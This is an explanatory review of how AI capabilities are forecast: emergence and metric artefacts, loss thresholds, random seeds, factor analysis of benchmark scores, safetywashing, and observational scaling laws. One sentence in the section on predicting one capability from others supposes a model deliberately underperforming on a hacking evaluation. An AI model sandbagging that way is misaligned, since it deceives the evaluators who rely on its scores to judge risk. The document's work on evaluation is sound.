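Fitting a scaling curve to benchmark scores requires small models that already score above chance. No small models do so on benchmarks where scores jump suddenly, a pattern usually called *emergence*. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the models themselves change suddenly or only their scores do, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested.

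### The original evidence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as training compute grows, then climbs well above chance once compute passes some threshold. The idea includes two claims, that the rise is sharp and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

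Wei and colleagues gathered published results from five families of models. Their eight main examples used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved problems before the real question. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

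Sudden jumps in ability can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, after training with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

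Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more, so a researcher who tried it on a smaller model would have had good reason to drop it.

### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, for instance as

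L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α < 0.

The probability that the model gets a single token right is then p = e^(−L), which also rises smoothly. Now suppose the answer is n tokens long and the evaluator gives a point only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others,

exact-match score ≈ pⁿ.

The chance of getting a long answer entirely right stays close to zero until the chance of getting each part right is high, and then it rises fast. A test with few questions can't distinguish a very low success rate from zero, and researchers often have only a few large models to plot. A smooth improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump.

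Take an answer of ten tokens:

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 32. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 would answer about 0.6% of questions correctly, so it would more likely than not score zero on a 100-question test.

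Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. How much this matters depends on how the mistakes cluster. If a model got every answer either entirely right or entirely wrong, its exact-match score would equal its per-token accuracy, so any jump in the first would also appear in the second.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its argument on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on answers four or five digits long jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. This is good evidence that the zeros in earlier graphs didn't reflect a complete lack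 of ability. But edit distance can give credit to a model that can't multiply, since it may still get the last digit of a product right.

Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for models they couldn't query. More than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in an earlier hand-made list appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Both are common ways to mark a test, so that figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use them. The LaMDA results are more persuasive, because the model's jumps under multiple-choice marking disappeared when the researchers applied the Brier score to the same tasks.

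"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports creating jumps on purpose in image models. A network for classifying handwritten characters improved steadily as it grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the network earned a point only for getting several classifications in a row correct.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, not that language models can't have any. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks kept improving while the scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would jump.

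### When the answer is a single letter

Compounding errors can't explain a jump on a test where the whole answer is one letter, and five of the eight main examples from 2022 were classification tasks. For these, the metric argument relies on the pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes the benchmark result at scale s as

A_s = P(Z_s > τ),

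where Z_s is a continuous underlying score and τ is the pass mark.

Accuracy rises more sharply when the questions are about equally hard for the model. Suppose the underlying scores follow a bell curve whose average moves from 2 units below the pass mark to 2 units above. Accuracy then rises from 2% to 98% if the standard deviation is 1, but only from 31% to 69% if it is 4. A pass mark can therefore produce a sudden jump on a test of similarly hard questions, but this seems a doubtful explanation for the jump on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

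The score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that averaging over many questions doesn't remove this difficulty, because shifting probability from one wrong answer to another lowers the score only if the second becomes more probable than the correct answer. The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps but didn't make results on individual questions predictable either, so a metric that removes a sharp jump doesn't necessarily let developers forecast accuracy.

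### A threshold in the loss

Training compute does not reliably indicate where a jump will occur. Meta's LLaMA-13B used less compute than the largest GPT-3 model but scored higher on MMLU, thanks to more training text and better filtering. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets.

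On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese, the three models with the longest training runs stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2. Beyond that point they improved gradually. Du and colleagues describe the pattern as

score above chance = f(L) if L < L*, and 0 otherwise,

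where L* is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls.

To test the metric argument, they remarked the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, on which lower is better, did improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

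The models were only getting better at spreading probability evenly across the answer choices. An improving Brier score is therefore weak evidence of a growing ability unless it beats the score from even guessing, so the LaMDA curves are less convincing than they first appear.

Du and colleagues didn't repeat the check on the mathematics problems. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, 2024) also found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA still appeared under a continuous measure based on probability. In a 2026 review of this literature, Lourie and colleagues concluded that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it.

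Performance rises gradually beyond the threshold, so these results support the claim that jumps are unpredictable better than the claim that they are sharp. A developer who knew L* could use the loss law to calculate how large a model must be to cross it. But Du and colleagues could find L* only by training models that crossed it, and the value of 2.2 holds only for their text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

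### Runs that differ only by chance

A model's starting weights and the order of its training data are random, and both depend on a number called the *seed*. Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that could add the longer numbers and models that couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

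No single-layer model could do the longer sums, however wide it was. Above the minimum size, the share of successful runs grew gradually, while the most common result jumped. Suppose a run scores either 5% or 90%, and the chance of the higher score is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to about 48% and then 73%. A developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see the small one fail and the large one succeed, with a sudden jump that is equally likely to come at the medium size or the large one.

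Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models and reset their top layers to random values, because training many large language models from scratch would have been too expensive. They continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's MMLU scores formed one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. The larger model's scores were all around or above 25%. The loss on the MMLU questions also formed clusters, but the loss on the training data didn't. This fits poorly with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining loss get the same scores.

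Much of the jump in the Qwen experiment came from models starting to answer in the required format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than about format. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and the runs that scored near 0% had failed to produce valid answers at all.

In a cleaner example, models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, using training examples that fitted two different rules. They were then tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer runs learned the correct rule and scored 100%, but some learned the other rule and scored 0%. Three-layer runs clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

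Later work found similar behaviour in ordinary pretrained models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced, changed suddenly at the same moment in training. Both papers are evidence that some jumps do not come from how answers are marked. However, both cover small models and jumps within a single training run, which may not lead to jumps between finished models of different sizes.

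If the results on seeds carry over to larger models, a failed test shows only that one training run lacks the ability. Another run with the same model size and data might have it.

### Anticipating a jump by fine-tuning small models

When every available model performs at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues produced a trend by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning is also used to elicit capabilities, but they used it to forecast how a later model would perform without fine-tuning.

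They modelled the score as a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold in the loss:

score = b + a · max(L* − L, 0).

Fine-tuning moved the bend to a higher loss, which means that weaker models started to succeed. More examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues described this shift as

L*(m) = k · (log m)^r + c,

where m is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, r and c are fitted constants. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted the curve. Then they extended it down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt, which gave a forecast of where the jump would occur without fine-tuning. The most informative points came from the smallest amounts of data that still produced a bend, often a few hundred examples.

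They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the jump. It also produced a range of likely thresholds, with most of the probability near the true one and a moderately long tail.

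A fourfold range is useful but short. On Word in Context, it would have covered only part of the gap between the largest GPT-3 model and PaLM. The tests were also retrospective, on benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump, so the researchers knew there was a threshold to find. An evaluator testing for a new dangerous ability wouldn't know whether one existed, and would also need several hundred good training examples of the dangerous task. But the method can still help an evaluator interpret a score of zero. If light fine-tuning brings a model above chance, the jump is probably closer than if heavy fine-tuning does nothing.

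### When only the finished task counts

Even where the metric argument is right, it may not reassure anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release. In the invented hacking test, the agent gets a point only for the secret string, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has not broken in. Snell and colleagues similarly object that in many practical and policy-relevant cases, the measure people care about may be inherently discontinuous.

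Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and the agent must get each one right on the first try. With 95% reliability per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and with 99% it succeeds about 61% of the time. Per-step reliability rises by only 4 percentage points, but the agent succeeds almost eight times as often, and the exact-match score accurately reflects that increase in danger.

The smooth measure is still useful as a warning, because it can show progress while the success rate for the whole task is too low to detect. Forecasting with it is harder, because small errors in per-step reliability compound over the steps. If that reliability is forecast at 95% but could be 94% or 96%, the success rate for the whole attack could be anywhere from 4.5% to 13%.

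A real agent can also notice a failed command and try another, which raises its success rate above the one calculated here. But one early mistake might ruin every later step. None of the experiments described here tested an agent on a long task, so they don't show which effect is larger. To forecast the success rate from the results of separate steps, an evaluator would have to measure how often agents recover from mistakes.

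## How capabilities correlate across models

A cheap test can replace an expensive one only if models that do well on the first also tend to do well on the second. Most pairs of benchmarks meet this condition. The reason is harder to establish, and it determines which models the cheap test will work for.

### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores don't dominate. The correlation between two columns is then the average product of their rescaled scores. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

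In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, a pattern psychologists call a *positive manifold*. He explained it with a single underlying ability, g. Researchers use two related methods to look for something similar in AI models.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the total variance is

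share = (1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 54% of the variance with twelve tests and 60% with five. If the tests are uncorrelated, it still explains 1/K of the variance with K tests, which is 8% for twelve and 20% for five. Using fewer tests therefore makes a general component look stronger.

*Factor analysis* assumes that unobserved abilities, the latent factors, produce the scores:

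zⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + uⱼ.

Here zⱼ is a model's rescaled score on test j, the f's are its levels of each ability (factor), and uⱼ is the part of the score specific to that test. The λ's are *loadings*, which measure how strongly the test depends on each factor. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The software searches for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations.

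The researcher must also decide how many factors to keep. In *parallel analysis*, a program shuffles each column separately to remove any relationship between the tests, then recalculates the factors, and repeats this many times. The researcher keeps only factors larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled data. Naming the factors takes judgement. Many different sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well, so researchers choose one that is easy to interpret, a step called rotation.

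Factors describe differences between models, so if every model in the table writes grammatical English, no grammar factor will appear, even if the tests depend heavily on grammar.

### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed results from Stanford's HELM benchmark and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this as the first analysis of this kind on language models. Three factors fitted best, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and these accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. The factors overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

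The three-factor model reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. The factor's highest loadings were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, so "reasoning" may not accurately describe what set those two models apart.

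In a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard of mostly open models. They had expected a structure borrowed from research on people, with a general factor above four narrower abilities: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. This structure failed because it required some variances to be negative, which is impossible. They settled on a general factor and one narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading.

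The average correlation between tests was 0.73 for the models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Measurement error explains some of the gap, because people get tired and distracted and take shorter tests, which makes their scores less reliable. A rough correction for reliability raises the human figure to about 0.6 and the models' figure to 0.75, which closes less than half of the gap. The tests were also rather similar, since nine of the twelve came from MMLU, and its three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or more.

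Later studies also found a large first factor. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated one to compare safety tests against. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores collected by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled published results for models from the major developers.

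| Study | Models | Tests | Result | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and a narrower one | 66% for the general factor |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | First component | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |
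| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. By the formula above, Krakauer's 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, and Ren's 71% to about 0.68. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also found that a few factors explain most of the variation, but it disagrees with the emphasis on a single number because models differed substantially in their mix of skills, which an overall score hides.

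### What remains after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer and more varied tests, including several in which agents operate computers. The first component captured about half the variance in scores and gave positive weight to tests as different as graduate-level science and computer-aided design. The second component, which was of borderline significance under parallel analysis, gave positive weight to agent tests and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest mathematics tests.

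The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch filled gaps in its table with scores from similar models, which may make models from the same family look more alike than they are. But the pattern also fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

Krakauer checked whether the first component's share changed when reasoning models arrived. On his five tests, the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released over the next six months. He attributes this to developers specialising, though each figure comes from only seven models. In the period after that, when OpenAI and DeepSeek released models that reason at length before answering, the share was 64% across four models and four tests. Four models are too few to establish that a second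 factor exists.

He also argues that models trade one skill for another. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between what was left were negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone produces almost the same result. The tests had nearly equal weights, so the subtraction makes each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. For K tests with equally variable remainders, the average correlation must be

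−1/(K − 1),

or −0.25 for five tests.

The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and scores on school mathematics correlated with scores on short programming problems. Krakauer calls these clusters reasoning and execution. But the reasoning tests are also harder, so the clusters may instead reflect difficulty, since scores on easy tests level off while scores on hard ones are still climbing.

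### Two explanations for a general factor

Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

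In an earlier version of this argument among psychologists, Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that Spearman's pattern would appear without any general ability if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities of equal importance and each test uses a random 70 of them. Two tests then share 49 on average, and their scores correlate at 49/70, or 0.70. This is close to the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found, and factor analysis would produce a strong general factor.

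Epoch suggests testing an unusual ability that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

### Training compute as a common cause

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation disappears. Training compute could play the part of age for models. To check, a researcher calculates the *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between tests x and y after removing the straight-line effect of a third variable z:

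r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose a cheap test and an expensive one correlate at 0.90 with each other, and each correlates at 0.90 with the logarithm of training compute. Their partial correlation, controlling for log compute, is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. Scores on the cheap test would predict scores on the expensive one very well across models of all sizes, but only moderately well among models trained with the same compute.

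The result changes quickly with the correlation between the tests and compute:

| Correlation of each test with log compute | Correlation between the tests at fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | −0.03 |

With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.95. That range includes nearly all the values in the table, so a small study can't determine how much of the relationship is due to compute.

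The range of models compared also affects how strongly their scores correlate across tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks in its collection, and correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. But it warns that wide ranges of release dates inflate such figures. Results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order.

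Researchers often can't hold compute fixed because developers don't disclose it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every one released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a result from METR.

The available substitutes suggest that the general factor isn't just a matter of size or age. When Krakauer removed the straight-line effect of release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. In the data from Ilić and Gignac, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and the average loading was 0.81. If size affects scores only through the general factor, each test correlates with size at about 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44. Holding size fixed would then lower the average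 correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.67. (Parameter count is an imperfect substitute for compute, because developers train some small models on a great deal of text.)

A low partial correlation wouldn't refute the deep explanation either. If extra compute works by raising one general ability, holding compute fixed also removes most of the variation in that ability.

### Other sources of correlation

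Training data can cause unrelated skills to improve together. A developer who adds a large collection of textbooks may improve a model's performance in law, medicine and physics at once. Developers who target the same popular benchmarks also tend to raise all of those scores with each release.

Near-copies of models can also inflate correlations. Suppose base model A scores higher than base model B on two tests, and other developers publish 100 lightly fine-tuned versions of each. A table of their scores has 200 rows but only two independent observations. The correlation between the tests is close to 1 because the rows cluster around two points, and two points always lie on a straight line.

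Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 were left, and the results barely changed. However, their strictest filter compared names and sizes, so it couldn't detect when two differently named models shared a base. Scores on their US history test were also bunched at two levels, with an excess kurtosis of −1.64, between the −1.2 of an even spread and the −2 of two equal spikes. Some of the high correlations may therefore come from a divide between models that could handle MMLU's questions at all and models that couldn't.

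The choice of tests limits which factors can appear. Burnell's language-modelling factor came from four tests that measured little except text prediction, and it probably would not have appeared without them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own strong general factor partly as evidence of a flaw in benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

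### Safety tests that track capability

Ren and colleagues put the first component to practical use. They gave each model a capability score,

capability score = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ,

where the w's are the weights of the first component. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, with every benchmark marked so that higher meant safer. Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

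More capable chat models scored worse on other safety tests. They were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back (a correlation of −0.67) and somewhat less resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training (−0.28 to −0.43). They also knew more about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.88 on a test called WMDP. The WMDP results suggest that people screening for dangerous abilities can use a general capability score as a fair guide to hazardous textbook knowledge in ordinary models.

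Whether a safety test tracks capability can also depend on how it is scored. Researchers use the Brier score to check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the score had a 0.96 correlation with MMLU accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

Ren and colleagues' data don't quite establish their conclusion that safety benchmarks highly correlated with capability are really measuring general capability. For the pretrained models in their study, the capability score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with training compute, so a safety property that improved with compute for a separate reason would also have correlated highly with capability. Their advice to publish each safety test's correlation with capability is sound either way.

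### Uneven profiles

A language model's score on one set of elementary mathematics questions is a less dependable guide to its score on another than a pupil's would be. The lowest correlation Ilić and Gignac found, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics exam. Both sets were short, but correcting for reliability raises the correlation only to about 0.44. One of the two sets correlated much more strongly, at 0.68, with questions about health.

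The categories researchers assigned to tests also matched the correlations poorly in other cases. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible continuation, as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematical tests in that category, but at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. Burnell's team labelled HellaSwag as specialist knowledge, but in their analysis it fell under the comprehension factor.

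Jo and Wilson cite studies in which models show only a superficial understanding of a concept. For example, a model might explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then write a poem that breaks it. Factor models treat whatever the factors don't explain as unrelated noise. If a model's failures depend on the question's format, scores on tests in the same format will be correlated, and the analysis may produce a factor that reflects the format but looks like an ability.

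There is little reason to expect the factors found in human abilities to appear in models, because a factor depends on how the members of a population differ, and models differ in ways that people don't. For example, in the data from Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50).

The general factor is better supported than the names given to the narrower ones. It has appeared in old and new models, open and closed ones, and on test sets with little in common. It also remained after researchers removed near-copies and controlled for release date. As long as developers keep training models in much the same way, predicting the next ordinary model's scores may not require knowing whether the factor comes from one deep ability or many separate efforts.

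Correlations between general scores and specific abilities can mislead when a developer deliberately weakens or strengthens one ability. WMDP was designed partly to test methods that remove hazardous knowledge from a model. If such a method works, the model's WMDP score falls while its general score stays high. A developer could also do the reverse and train a model of middling general ability on specialist virology. The correlations come mostly from models that had received neither treatment, so a general score would overestimate the first model's hazardous knowledge and underestimate the second's.

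## Predicting one capability from tests of others

Suppose an evaluator uses cheap tests to predict scores on the invented hacking test, which has a safety threshold of 50%. Suppose also that the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model predicted to score 30% has a 0.6% chance of scoring above the threshold, so the evaluator might reasonably skip the hacking test. For a model predicted to score 42%, the chance is 16%, which is too high to ignore.

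After the test, the prediction also helps evaluators spot results that need investigating. Suppose the predicted score is 40% and the agent scores 20%. The prediction error of 8 points and the test's own standard error of about 3 points combine to √(8² + 3²), or 8.5 points, so a 20-point gap would rarely arise by chance. The evaluator should look for a broken tool, a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance by the model. A score far above the prediction might mean that answers leaked into the training data, or that the developer trained the model for this kind of task.

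### Scaling laws from other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train enough models to fit a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 pretrained models from 21 families that other developers had already published. The difficulty with mixing families is that the same amount of compute produces more ability in some than in others. Ruan and colleagues therefore put a short list of general abilities, S, between the compute and the score:

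S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

score on the target task ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α))).

C is training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into each ability. The weights β and the constant α are specific to the target task and are the same for every family.

They found S by applying principal component analysis to scores on eight common benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance. The first was roughly an overall average, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

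An evaluator can predict a finished model's scores without the compute equation, by getting S from the cheap benchmarks and putting it into the second equation. The method therefore works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. But predicting the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet requires a forecast of its S.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weak models and tested them on strong ones. For most pretrained models, they divided the two groups at the training compute of Llama 2 7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. This is a harder test than setting models aside at random, and it is closer to the evaluator's situation, because the next model to evaluate is usually stronger than the last.

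On four BIG-Bench tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where scores would rise steeply. Curves based on compute alone predicted this much less well. Two of the tasks were short arithmetic problems. To keep the prediction from being trivial for these, the researchers had to lower the dividing line and remove GSM8K, which also involves arithmetic, from the cheap benchmarks. An evaluator should be suspicious of a cheap test that predicts well because it contains much of the target task.

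They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up on the BIG-Bench tasks. This is better evidence than a retrospective test, but it covers only the four months just before developers began to release reasoning models.

For agents, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that take many steps. They set aside the top 10% of models on each: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. Predictions based on much weaker models were close in all three cases, and scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval contributed heavily to them. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to replace agent tests with short questions, but the evidence is only three scores from two models. Those scores were also averages over many tasks, which are easier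 to predict than results on individual tasks.

The method can also predict how much a prompting technique will help. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores under ordinary prompting and another to scores when models wrote out their reasoning first. The gap between the curves is the expected gain at each level of ability. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the gains of stronger ones well, both for written reasoning and for a majority vote over five attempts. Twelve carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so an evaluator with a new test doesn't need to run it on every public model.

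### Predicting a model before its developer trains it

Ruan and colleagues' compute equation gives each family its own slope and starting point, and most families have too few models to estimate both. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, assume instead that extra resources help every family in the same way and that families differ only in where they start:

skill k of family i = a_ik + b_k · log N + c_k · log D + d_k · log N · log D.

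N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Only the starting point a_ik depends on the family, and it accounts for everything else the developer did, such as filtering the data or fine-tuning the model. Each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills. A single small model is enough to estimate a family's starting point, and the formula then predicts scores for larger models that may not exist.

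Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each family, they gave Sloth data from only the smallest model and predicted the scores of the rest. Sloth often had smaller errors than simpler formulas, including one from Epoch AI's earlier work that didn't use family information. It did about as well as or better than a version that fitted each benchmark separately, which supports the idea that a few skills underlie scores on many benchmarks.

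The fitted skill that the researchers named reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while the one they named knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and data. These names are subjective, and the third skill, instruction following, lost its clear meaning when the researchers fitted four skills instead of three.

### Item response theory

Both methods start from whole benchmark scores. *Item response theory*, which psychometricians developed for human exams, starts from single questions. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

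P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a minimum probability to allow for guessing.

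Take a weak model with an ability of 0, a strong one with an ability of 2, and three questions with a discrimination of 1.5:

| Difficulty of the question | Weak model's chance | Strong model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | 99% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% |

The middle question separates the two models far better than the others. An answer's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. For the strong model, the middle question provides about 14 times as much information as the easy one. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can therefore drop most of a benchmark and keep the questions that a model could plausibly get either right or wrong. Maia Polo and colleagues note that such methods have reduced the computation needed for an evaluation by a factor of up to 140.

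Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit a table of models' answers. These estimates depend on which models are in the table, and a question that no model has answered has no difficulty estimate.

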